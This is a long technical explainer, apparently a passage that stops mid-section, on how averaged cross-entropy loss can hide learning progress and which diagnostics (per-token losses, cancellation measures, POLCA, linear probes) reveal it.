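# Whether Cross-Entropy Loss Hides Learning Progress, and Which Training Diagnostics Reveal It

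## What cross-entropy loss measures and what a flat curve can mean

Developers train language models, and almost all other neural networks that choose among a fixed set of answers, by minimizing cross-entropy loss. This loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct answers, so lower is better. Training a large model can take weeks or months, and the curve developers watch most closely is the loss averaged over many predictions. A falling curve means that the predictions are improving on average. A flat curve often means that the model has stopped learning, but the average can also stay level while the model changes internally or its predictions change on parts of the data. A developer who assumes that a flat curve means learning has stopped may end training too early, or may miss the point at which the model acquires an ability that calls for new tests or safeguards.

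### From scores to nats

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If u(w) is the logit of token w, then

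p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v)), with the sum over all tokens v.

The training text supplies the right answer, because the next token already stands there. The loss on that one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −log p(correct) = log Σ exp(u(v)) − u(correct).

Cross-entropy loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to lower the average loss over a batch of text.

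Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a toy example in *Speech and Language Processing* with a vocabulary of four words. The context is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.320, 2.460, 1.105 and 0.607. Dividing each by their sum, about 7.49, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability assigned to the actual next word, so it is 0.81 nats if the next word is "all" and 2.51 nats if it is "that". A loss of exactly 1 nat corresponds to a probability of 1/*e*, about 37 percent.

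A model that spreads its probability evenly over V tokens has a loss of log V, and an untrained model starts near that level. Log V is 1.39 nats for the four words above and 10.83 nats for the 50,304-token vocabulary used in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026). The loss generally cannot reach zero, because many contexts allow more than one continuation. Its minimum is the entropy of the next token given its context, which is the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies next-token prediction to particle physics, calls the gap between log V and this minimum the "learnable window".

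Nobody knows the floor for natural text. Researchers estimate it as the constant in a formula that sets the loss equal to that constant plus terms that shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ajroldi and colleagues obtained a constant of 1.42 nats from one formula and 1.03 from another, so the estimate depends a good deal on the formula.

### Confidence and correctness

Accuracy is the share of predictions in which the correct answer ranks first, and it does not always change with the loss. In the four-word example, "all" is the correct word and already ranks first. If training raises its logit from 1.2 to 2.2, its probability rises from 0.44 to 0.68 and the loss falls from 0.81 to 0.38 nats, but accuracy stays the same. If the correct word were instead "the", which ranks second with a probability of 0.33, raising its logit from 0.9 to 1.3 would make it rank first. Accuracy on this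 token would rise from zero to one, while the loss would fall only from 1.11 to 0.86 nats.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes the same distinction using the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The answer is correct whenever the margin is positive, but the loss also depends on the size of the gaps between the correct class's logit and the others. For example, a classifier with 100 classes might assign a probability of 1.1 percent to the correct class and just under 1 percent to each of the others. Its answer is correct, but its loss is 4.51 nats, compared with 4.61 for a uniform guess. A model can therefore classify every example correctly at any positive loss below the logarithm of the number of classes.

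A very low loss guarantees high accuracy on the data it was measured on, though accuracy can also be high when the loss is high. If a wrong answer ranks first, the right one has at most half of the probability, so the loss on that prediction is at least log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the average loss is 0.01 nats, at most about 1.4 percent of predictions can be wrong.

### Which loss is flat

Training loss is the loss on the data used to update the weights. Held-out loss, or validation loss, is the loss on data that developers keep out of training. Ajroldi and colleagues, for instance, compute it on a fixed set of 204,800 sequences, about 838 million tokens.

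When a model passes through its data only once, each batch is new to it when the loss is recorded, so the training loss is close to a held-out loss on similar text. When a run repeats its data, the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss reaches a minimum and then rises. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) starts from this pattern. Small experiments on arithmetic may repeat a few hundred examples thousands of times, and a model can then fit its training data perfectly and fail on everything else. Anyone reporting a flat loss therefore needs to specify whether it is the training loss or the held-out loss.

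It also needs a tolerance. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measure flatness over a window of training by the relative variation

v = (highest loss in the window / lowest loss in the window) − 1.

If the loss ranges from 2.80 to 3.00 nats, v is 0.071, or 7.1 percent. A 10 percent plateau is a window in which v is at most 0.1. v is computed from the raw loss at every update, because smoothing can hide spikes and oscillations. This definition allows a steady fall of 5 percent, and it does not require that the weights have settled or that the loss is as low as it could be. Any curve is flat over a short enough window, so a claim that the loss has plateaued should include the window's length.

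Because v is a ratio, it is the same in nats and in bits, but a given tolerance allows different absolute changes at different losses. A 10 percent plateau allows the loss to move by about 0.3 nats when it is near 3 nats, but only by about 0.001 nats when it is near 0.01. The ratio also understates the relative change in the loss that training can still remove, because it includes irreducible loss. A fall from 2.5 to 2.4 nats gives a v of about 4 percent, but the removable part varies by about 7 percent if 1.03 nats are irreducible, and by about 10 percent if 1.42 nats are.

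Looking at the curve is a poor substitute for this calculation because its appearance depends on the axes. If the vertical axis runs from 0 to 11 nats to fit a whole training run, a fall from 3.00 to 2.80 covers less than 2 percent of the plot's height. On an axis from 2.7 to 3.1, the same fall covers half the height. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan plot their training loss twice largely for this reason, once beside the held-out loss and once on its own scale. The horizontal axis also matters. On a logarithmic axis from update 1 to update 100,000, the second half of training occupies 6 percent of the width, so a slow late decline can look steep. On a linear axis, the early fall looks steep and the rest looks level.

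### A skill that affects one token in ten thousand

Even a carefully measured plateau shows only that the average loss has stopped falling. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the held-out loss as the mean of the losses on individual tokens, each in its own context. Every token has the same weight, so a skill that matters for few tokens can contribute only a little to the average.

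Suppose that a model acquires a skill that affects 1 token in 10,000, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 1. In terms of probability this is a large change: the correct token goes from 0.7 percent to 37 percent. The aggregate loss, meaning the average over all tokens, falls by

(1/10,000) × (5 − 1) = 0.0004 nats.

That is 0.02 percent of an average loss of 2 nats, which is too small to see on a plot and smaller than the differences that can appear between repeated runs. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of methods for training with low-precision numbers, three runs of the same recipe differed in held-out loss by up to about 0.04 percent for one model and 0.064 percent for another. Those differences are two to three times the effect of the new skill, and three runs may understate the true spread.

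Comparisons within a single run are less noisy because the starting weights and held-out tokens stay the same across measurements. But the loss on the other 9,999 tokens also changes, and if it rises by an average of 0.0004 nats, it cancels the gain in the aggregate loss.

The skill is still easy to measure once you know which tokens it affects, which is the difficult part. A held-out set as large as that of Ajroldi and colleagues would contain about 84,000 of these tokens, and a drop of 4 nats in their average loss would be unmistakable.

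### Three meanings of "loss hides learning"

Writers who say that loss hides learning may be making any of three independent claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The mildest case is that the outputs improve on only a small subset of the data, as in the example just given. The loss on that subset falls, but averaging it with the loss on the rest of the data leaves the aggregate curve flat. To confirm this, a researcher needs losses for separate tokens or groups of tokens at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Individual token losses fluctuate, so a search through a million of them will turn up some that fell by chance. The researcher should therefore either choose the group by a rule fixed beforehand, such as all the answers to three-digit sums, or check that the fall recurs in a second run.

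A bolder claim is that the model's internal features improve while its outputs do not, even on the task those features are relevant to. The loss is then also flat on the relevant tokens, so splitting it more finely doesn't help, and the evidence has to come from inside the network. A network computes vectors of internal activations between its input and its logits, and each vector is a representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input, or of an intermediate computation, that an observer can read from the representation, such as the carry in a long addition. Researchers usually read a feature with a linear probe, a simple linear model trained on the frozen activations to recover it. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) treats the training loss and the learned representation as separate things to measure.

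To show that a model is learning a feature while its loss is flat, a probe for that feature must improve from checkpoint to checkpoint, on examples it wasn't trained on, while the task loss stays within a stated tolerance. The probe also needs a baseline, because even an untrained network's activations carry a good deal of information about its input. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "quiet features" for features learned before the task loss starts its rapid fall. For their baseline, they fit the same probes to an identical network with random weights. A successful probe doesn't establish whether the model uses the feature. To test that, researchers can erase the feature from the activations and see whether the predictions get worse.

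A related test evaluates the representation as a whole. Researchers fit a new output layer to the frozen features and compare its predictions with the model's own. The new layer is used only for measurement, not in training. If it does well where the model does badly, the features can support better predictions than the model currently makes. The model still lacks the capability to do the task well until its own outputs improve.

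The remaining claim is that held-out performance improves while the training loss stays level. The best-known case is grokking, in which a model fits its training data early but becomes accurate on held-out data much later. The evidence for this claim is the raw training loss over a stated window, with its relative variation, and held-out accuracy over the same window. The window should be chosen before the results are in, because it is usually easy to find a level enough stretch afterwards. Held-out loss should be reported too. If it falls steeply during the window, the improvement is hidden only in the training loss, and a developer who plots held-out loss will see it at once.

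Many experiments of this kind use weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a factor slightly below one at each update. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, and a weight subject only to decay halves in about 6,900 updates. Weight decay can therefore keep the weights moving after the model has fitted its data. It also limits how large the logits grow, so the training loss can level off above zero when it would otherwise keep falling towards it. The reported loss should be the cross-entropy alone, as it is for Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, because a total that included a penalty on the size of the weights could look flat if the penalty shrank while the cross-entropy rose.

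This last claim hardly applies to a run that passes through its data once, whose training loss already approximates a held-out loss. Naidu and colleagues, who train for at most one pass, distinguish their experiments from grokking for much the same reason. Their models start out performing poorly on both training and test data, with no early stage of memorization.

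## How averaging over tokens hides sudden learning

A smooth loss curve can be the sum of many abrupt ones. Suppose that a held-out set contains 1,000 groups of tokens of equal size, and that a model starts to learn a new group every 100 steps, a step being one update of the weights. The loss on each group stays level, falls by 3 nats over 2,000 steps, and then stays level again. At any moment about 20 groups are in the middle of their fall, each at a rate of 1.5 nats per 1,000 steps, while the other 980 contribute nothing. The aggregate loss therefore falls by

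(20/1,000) × 1.5 = 0.03 nats per 1,000 steps.

The average loss keeps falling at this rate for about 100,000 steps, and its curve looks like a straight line, although each group's loss falls 50 times faster than the average while that group is improving.

The aggregate loss in this example falls smoothly, by 3 nats in total. Most of the experiments in this section likewise bear on whether a steady decline can hide sudden changes, not on whether a plateau can. Averaging produces a plateau only when very few tokens improve, as with the skill that affects one token in ten thousand, or when rising losses on other tokens cancel the gains.

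The shape of the average loss curve depends on when each group's loss falls. If the falls are evenly spaced, the curve is a straight line. If the model learns many groups early and fewer and fewer later, the curve drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly, as the loss of a real language model does.

### The quanta hypothesis

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this picture to explain why the removable part of a language model's loss follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to the size of the model, or the amount of training, raised to a fixed negative exponent. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. How often each quantum is needed also follows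 a power law, so a few are needed constantly and most only rarely.

The derivation is short. Let p(k) be the share of tokens that depend on the k-th quantum, proportional to k^−(α+1) for some positive number α. The average loss on those tokens is b before the model learns the quantum and a afterwards. A model that has the first n quanta then has a loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ a + C·n^−α,

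where C is a constant. The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing, and the tail of a power law adds up to another power law. To get a curve over training time, assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. After S steps the model has a number of quanta proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), and the removable loss shrinks as S^(−α/(α+1)). Every individual gain is a jump, but the curve has no visible steps.

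Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to match these assumptions. In each of its 500 tasks, the network must determine whether a particular set of 3 bits, out of 100, contains an odd number of ones. Extra input bits indicate which task applies. With α set to 0.4, the hundredth task is about 630 times rarer than the first. When a small network was trained on the mixture, the loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, as expected, at a different time for each task, while the mean loss fell smoothly and roughly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but since the researchers built this structure into the data, it doesn't show that natural text has the same structure.

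Michaud and colleagues' evidence from real text is more mixed. They recorded the loss on about 10 million held-out tokens for seven Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly between one model size and the next, but on most it improved at several sizes. They call the first kind "monogenic", since a single quantum seems to determine the loss on them, and the second "polygenic". Polygenic tokens don't refute the hypothesis, because a token may need several quanta, but they make it hard to test, because any gradual curve can be written as a sum of enough small steps. The comparison is also coarse, since each model is on average about 2.6 times as large as the one before, and comparing finished models can't show when an improvement happened during training.

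In the same measurements, most of the mean loss comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats). Losses close to zero are by far the most common, but they add little to the mean. The aggregate loss therefore largely reflects the tokens that the model still predicts badly.

### Learning times of single tokens

Wang and colleagues followed individual tokens through training. For each held-out token in its context, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its loss ℓ at step t:

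ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The loss starts near ℓ_end + Δ and finishes near ℓ_end, so Δ is the size of the fall. The center of the fall, τ, is the token's learning time. λ is the sharpness of the fall, and the middle 80 percent of the fall takes about 4.4/λ steps if t counts steps. Because real token losses can also rise, the fit allows Δ to be negative.

The rate at which this curve falls is a bump, or pulse, that peaks at τ with a height of Δλ/4 and has an area of Δ. The average of these pulses over all tokens is the rate at which the aggregate loss falls. If the pulses all have about the same shape g and differ only in their timing, then

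−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ,

where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times. In words, the aggregate loss falls quickly at the steps where many tokens are near their learning time and slowly where few are.

Wang and colleagues ran their main test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They sorted its tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the groups' average pulses had similar shapes. The learning times had a long tail, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. When they replaced every token's pulse with the average pulse, the formula still closely reproduced the slope of the held-out loss. They repeated the analysis on 19-million-parameter models with three data mixtures and two ways of splitting text into tokens. The reconstruction accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variation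 in the slope.

The project included over 110 runs with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens, though no run had both. One sweep of 50 runs trained 290-million-parameter models on 1 to 35 billion tokens. Another trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The reconstruction also worked in these sweeps, but their horizontal axis is the amount of data or the model size, so a token's "learning time" is the amount of data or model size at which its loss drops. Only the analyses over training steps describe what happens during a run.

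On average, models learn tokens from books, papers and general web pages early, mathematics and factual text later, and explicit reasoning, question answering and code last. They also learn rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that require a long context to predict later than those that don't. So late in a run, when the aggregate loss is falling more slowly, the tokens on which the model is still improving come disproportionately from the harder material.

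A synthetic experiment tested whether the distribution of learning times causes the shape of the loss curve. The task was arithmetic modulo 23 on expressions of ten different lengths, and only the answer counted towards the loss. The loss on each answer started near log 23 (3.14 nats), the value for a uniform guess, and later fell towards zero, with shorter expressions falling first. When all ten lengths were equally common, the aggregate loss declined in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law. In a second dataset, the frequency of each length was roughly proportional to its inverse square, and the reconstruction also tracked the resulting curve. The model and training procedure were the same for both datasets, so the difference between the curves came from the data.

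### Would a sigmoid also fit a gradual decline?

A good sigmoid fit is limited evidence of sudden learning, because a sigmoid can also fit gradual declines. Near its center, a sigmoid is almost straight, and within 1/λ of τ it departs from its tangent line by less than 2 percent of Δ. A token whose loss fell in a straight line throughout training would therefore get an excellent fit with a small λ and a large Δ, and the sigmoid's flat parts would lie outside the training run. Well after its center, a sigmoid decays approximately as e^(−λ(t−τ)), so a loss that declined exponentially from the first checkpoint would also fit, with τ before that checkpoint.

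To show a sudden fall, a trajectory needs level stretches before and after the fall within the run, and the fall must be short relative to the run's length. A sigmoid should also predict checkpoints left out of the fit better than a straight line or a power law does. Wang and colleagues reject power-law decline for single tokens after looking at representative trajectories, which is weaker evidence than such a comparison. They published 50 more trajectories that show localized falls throughout training, but chose them for their high signal. They describe the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main fall in noisy data and don't claim it is an exact law.

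Successfully reconstructing the aggregate slope also doesn't show whether individual tokens' losses fall suddenly or slowly. If each fitted curve passes through the middle of its token's losses, the fits will average to something close to the true aggregate in either case. Replacing the separate pulses with a common one does test whether early and late falls are similar in form, but broad pulses could pass that test too. The pulses compared are also averages over many tokens, so their close agreement is little evidence of how much single tokens vary.

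The typical fall is also modest. The median Δ in the large run is 0.815 nats, so the probability of the correct token rises by a factor of about 2.3, for example from 10 to 23 percent. This is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the word "learned" suggests.

The experiments establish more firmly that tokens improve at different times, and that these times depend partly on the data. In three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same tokens fell at similar steps. In the arithmetic task, two models trained on different mixtures of lengths learned 5,955 shared examples in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87. The order was less stable for examples learned late.

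Learning times can also help select training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter reference model, estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens, and scored each training sample by the share of its tokens whose learning times lay between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-scoring samples and fewer of the low-scoring ones. The held-out loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original data. Updating the mixture throughout training gave a speed-up of about 1.12 times in a model trained on 5 billion tokens. Neither figure includes the compute used for the reference run, which is worthwhile only if developers use the same data repeatedly. The gain supports the idea that a model benefits most from examples it is about to learn. But it would appear even if each token's loss fell gradually, because training on more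 of the text a model is currently improving on should help either way.

### Gains that cancel losses

A loss curve can also slow down because progress on some tokens comes at the expense of others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call this zero-sum learning in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained language models of 14 to 472 million parameters and found that the loss falls fast at first, then slows abruptly after about 5,000 to 6,000 steps, which they call loss deceleration. On log-log axes, the curve looks like two straight lines that meet at a bend. Published curves for OLMo, an open family of language models, bend in the same way at 1 and 7 billion parameters.

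The loss continues to fall after the bend. Each doubling of training steps lowers it by about 0.9 percent in the 14-million-parameter model, 2.4 percent in the 472-million-parameter model and 3.6 percent in OLMo 7B. Whether this counts as a plateau depends on the model. The smallest model's fitted lines meet at 4.05 nats, which is 4.4 percent above its final loss of 3.88 and well within a 10 percent tolerance. OLMo 7B's lines meet at 2.64 nats, 30 percent above its final loss of 2.03.

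To measure cancellation, Mircea and colleagues compare the net change in loss with the total amount of change in both directions:

D = 1 − |sum of the token changes| / sum of their absolute values.

If one token improves by 0.5 nats and another worsens by 0.4, the net change is 0.1 and the total movement is 0.9, so D is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89. D is zero if all tokens move in the same direction and one if the changes cancel completely. If M is the mean absolute change per token, the size of the change in the aggregate loss is M × (1 − D).

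During deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of 10. At the later values, improvements of about 0.26 nats per token and deteriorations of about 0.24 leave a net gain of 0.025, so the aggregate loss shows only one twentieth of the total movement.

Not all of this movement is learning. If token losses only fluctuated at random, the changes would also nearly cancel and D would be close to one. Mircea and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing step t with step 2t instead of with the next step. They find that D is lower over longer intervals, which is consistent with part of it being short-lived oscillation. Some cancellation is also unavoidable. Training moves the weights according to the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. At any minimum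 of the average loss, the gradients of the separate tokens add up to zero, so they must oppose each other as training approaches a minimum. It is therefore unsurprising that D rises as the curve slows. The more informative finding is that M stays large, with the losses on individual tokens still changing by half a nat on average while the aggregate hardly moves.

There is evidence that opposed gradients cause the cancellation. After the bend, the change predicted from a token's gradient closely matches the actual change in its loss. It seems less likely that the updates were overshooting narrow valleys in the loss, because the loss became flatter along the update direction as deceleration set in. Larger models show less cancellation after the bend. The experiments cover only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, trained on web text. The gradient analysis also covers only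 single steps, while the cancellation builds up over many.

This account of the slowdown differs from that of Wang and colleagues, who attribute it to fewer and fewer tokens reaching their learning time. The two are at least partly compatible, because a sigmoid fitted over a whole run smooths out the temporary rises and falls that D counts.

### A shift in the generated text

Besides the separate token losses, researchers can examine the text a model writes for changes that the average obscures. Hong and Hong (2025) did this in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds, and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. They counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

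Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of distinct incorrect words peaked at about the same time and then fell sharply. The word "you" replaced the letter "y" and the fragment "yo". Here too, the training and held-out losses kept falling smoothly, with no corresponding jump.

Hong and Hong interpret the shift as a phase transition, an abrupt reorganization like the freezing of water, and argue that several independent statistics place it at the same point in training. Two of those statistics are less independent than they appear, because an increase in correct words could change both. For the first, the study counts the correct words in each 21-word window and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare and unrelated events. It moved from about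 1 to below 1 for correct words, and the other way for incorrect words. If each word were correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio would be 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. A rise in p from near zero to near one would then make the two ratios swap places as reported, without any reorganization beyond an increase in correct words. The study's other main statistic, the distance between the counts and a fitted Poisson distribution, would change for the same reason. A steady rise in p would not explain why the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the shift, though a temporary increase in errors could.

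Scoring whole words can also make a gradual change look sudden. A five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are. If the probability of each correct letter rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the loss per letter falls by only 0.29 nats, but the probability of the whole word rises from 8 to 33 percent. It is also unclear how the study sampled text, because it reports both a temperature of 1, which implies random sampling, and a greedy choice of the top-ranked character. Under greedy choice, the output can change abruptly when one character's probability overtakes another's, even if both probabilities are changing slowly. The study covers one model size and one small dataset. It shows that the loss curve does not indicate when this model begins to write recognizable words, but whether anything sudden happened inside the network remains open.

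### Splitting the loss by direction of weight change

Polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills, are a problem for every method that uses token losses. If the model learns those skills at different times, the token's own loss may be smooth for the same reason that the average over tokens is. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divide each token's loss change among directions in which the weights move. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), assumes that a skill corresponds roughly to one such direction.

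A model with 9 million weights can move in 9 million independent directions, so POLCA first selects a few along which the loss is strongly curved. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes this curvature, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions of greatest curvature. At intervals during training, POLCA computes the leading eigenvector after removing the directions already chosen, and adds it to the set. Some of these directions reflect oscillation instead of lasting progress, so POLCA discards any along which the average loss rises over the run.

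Next comes the allocation. Between two checkpoints, the part of a token's loss change that belongs to direction b is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

plus a correction for curvature. If the token's loss falls by 2 nats per unit of distance along b, and the weights move 0.01 units that way, the method credits b with a fall of 0.02 nats. Adding up these amounts from the start of training gives the token's projected loss along b. One token thus has as many curves as there are directions.

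The last stage groups tokens with similar curves, separately for each direction. It first drops tokens whose projected loss rises along that direction, an average of 2,361 out of 5,000 in the addition experiment. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then gathers the rest into dense groups and sets outliers aside. Because each direction has its own clusters, a token can belong to several groups, one for each skill needed to predict it.

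Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on the addition of three-digit numbers, where the relevant skills are known in advance. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters for 10,000 steps and ran the analysis with 50 directions on the 5,000 digits of 1,250 held-out answers. Clustering the digits by their ordinary loss curves, which the study calls exact loss, largely grouped them by position (thousands, hundreds, tens or units) but did not separate digits that receive a carry from those that don't. Carries made up at most 51.4 percent of any cluster, which is hardly better than chance, since with random digits a carry reaches the tens in 45 percent of sums and the hundreds in 49.5 percent. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3 percent of the digits received a carry, and the cluster contained 74 percent of the carries left after outliers were removed.

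The study also counted clusters with a hidden breakthrough, defined as one that starts after step 1,000, when the mean loss has leveled off. 35.5 percent of POLCA's clusters had one, compared with none of the clusters based on exact loss. The variants in the following table help show where the difference comes from.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
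|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss change assigned to 50 individual weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 30.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

Random directions reach 0.902, so most of the improvement in separating carries doesn't depend on the Hessian. Splitting the loss along almost any set of directions seems to help. Some of the gain may also come from more attempts, because the score is taken from the best cluster across up to 50 directions, whereas exact loss is clustered only once. Hidden breakthroughs, however, are rare with random directions and common with all the versions that use Hessian eigenvectors.

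The definition of a breakthrough is generous, however. For each curve f, it takes the step t that maximizes

[f(t + 100) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − 100)],

and calls a cluster's breakthrough hidden if the average of these steps is later than 1,000. Every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, and the definition sets no minimum size for it, so a small bend late in training can qualify. As printed, the formula is also largest where a falling curve levels off, which is the end of a drop and not its start. Exact loss curves, on the other hand, fall steeply before step 1,000, which makes a score of zero close to inevitable. The contrast between 35.5 and 0 percent is therefore less telling than the plotted curves, in which groups of digits with carries fall abruptly along one direction while their median exact loss is smoother.

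Projected loss can fall without any improvement in the model's answers, because it is one term in a sum and changes along other directions can offset it. The fifty directions may also miss some of the movement of the 9 million weights. Of the experiments in this section, the addition run after step 1,000 comes closest to showing sudden change while the aggregate loss stays flat, but the sudden change is in a component of the loss. Confirming that the model learned to carry at that moment would require a test of its outputs or a probe for the carry.

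For natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps and analyzed 12,600 held-out tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded 4 along which the average loss rose. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe with at most two parts of speech. One cluster consists of cases where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename a preceding noun improve while similar phrases in lists get worse, so gains and losses offset each other on a small scale. Clustering on exact loss recovered only a simple skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens, and showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

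This evidence is weaker than the addition result because there is no list of correct skills to compare the clusters with. The researchers refined the labels by hand after reading the examples nearest the center of each cluster. Parts of speech such as nouns are common enough that some random groups of tokens would also get a simple label, so 22 out of 26 means little without a count for random groups of the same size. This kind of labeling would also miss skills that don't follow grammatical categories.

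The main obstacle to using POLCA on larger models is the amount of computing it requires, which includes repeated Hessian calculations, a gradient for each token, and closely spaced checkpoints. With fewer checkpoints, the curves it clusters would have less detail. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using directions that take less computation to find. Random directions separate carries nearly as well, but they miss almost all of the late breakthroughs. It is still unclear which directions are best, because a single eigenvector may mix several skills, and directions that match skills more cleanly might not meet the method's requirement that they be at right angles to each other.

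## Intermediate steps learned before the loss falls

If a model has learned an intermediate step but cannot yet use it, no breakdown of the loss will reveal it. Naidu and colleagues looked for these "quiet features" by training small transformers on problems with well-known algorithms, so they could check for the intermediate steps inside the network.

### Ten tasks with known algorithms

Five of the ten tasks concern graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by edges: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest path, topological sorting and minimum spanning tree. Two others are binary addition and multiplication. In "majority of majorities", the model splits a string of bits into four groups, takes the majority in each, and takes the majority of the four results. In the maximum subarray task, it finds the unbroken stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum, and in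 activity selection, it finds the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. Each problem and its solution form one string of tokens, and only the solution counts towards the loss. All numbers start with their lowest bit, so the model can work in the same order as someone adding on paper.

The study consists of 18,544 single-pass training runs, with 1,316 to 3,565 for each task. Naidu and colleagues set compute budgets from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (10¹⁶ for multiplication). At each budget, they tried many combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate, and kept the run with the lowest held-out loss.

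On six tasks, the best loss has clear slow and fast phases as compute increases. For addition, majority of majorities, activity selection and maximum subarray, the loss stays roughly constant and then drops to near zero. For multiplication and breadth-first search, it declines gradually before the steep drop. The other four tasks all involve graphs, and some of them also show two phases when model size is fixed and only the amount of data varies. Problem length also matters, since maximum subarray has no slow phase for sequences of 16 numbers or fewer.

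Each point on these curves is a separate finished run with its own learning-rate schedule. A flat stretch therefore means that a larger budget did not produce a better model, not that the loss plateaued within a run. Naidu and colleagues also found the two phases within single runs, which these curves alone could not show. They describe the loss in the slow phase as stagnant or slowly decreasing, but give no numerical tolerance.

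### Probing for the steps

After reading bit i of a sum, a model must predict bit i + 1, which requires the next bit of each number and the carry from position i. Naidu and colleagues probed for the carry and for the next bit of the first number. In multiplication, they probed for the carries from adding the last partial product to the others. Breadth-first search visits the vertices of a graph in order of their distance from a starting vertex. For this task, they probed for the queue, which holds the vertices discovered but not yet explored, and the adjacency list, which holds the neighbors of the current vertex. In maximum subarray, they probed for whether the previous number is negative and for the largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number.

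The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each model, token position and layer, using 10,000 problems that the model had not been trained on. For each position, they chose the layer whose probe had the lowest training loss and tested that probe on 1,000 further problems. They used logistic regression for yes-or-no features such as the carry, one logistic regression per vertex for the queue, and ordinary linear regression for numerical features.

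During the slow phase, probes recovered four features better than they did from networks with random weights: the carries in addition and in multiplication, the queue, and the sign of the previous number. The same features appeared early within single runs. Features for early token positions generally appeared first, but in breadth-first search those for later positions did. Probes could read other features, which Naidu and colleagues call "loud", only as the loss fell or afterwards. These include the first operand in 16-bit addition and the start times in activity selection.

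The division between quiet and loud features isn't always consistent. The ablation results list the first operand as quiet, and the study's discussion calls adjacency in breadth-first search an early feature even though adjacency lists are listed as loud. Quiet features also don't account for all six slow phases. The study reports no probes for majority of majorities, and the only feature it reports for activity selection is loud.

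### Why knowing the carry may not lower the loss

Binary addition shows how a model can learn a necessary step without any benefit to its output. Each bit of the sum is the exclusive-or of two operand bits and a carry:

s = x ⊕ y ⊕ c,

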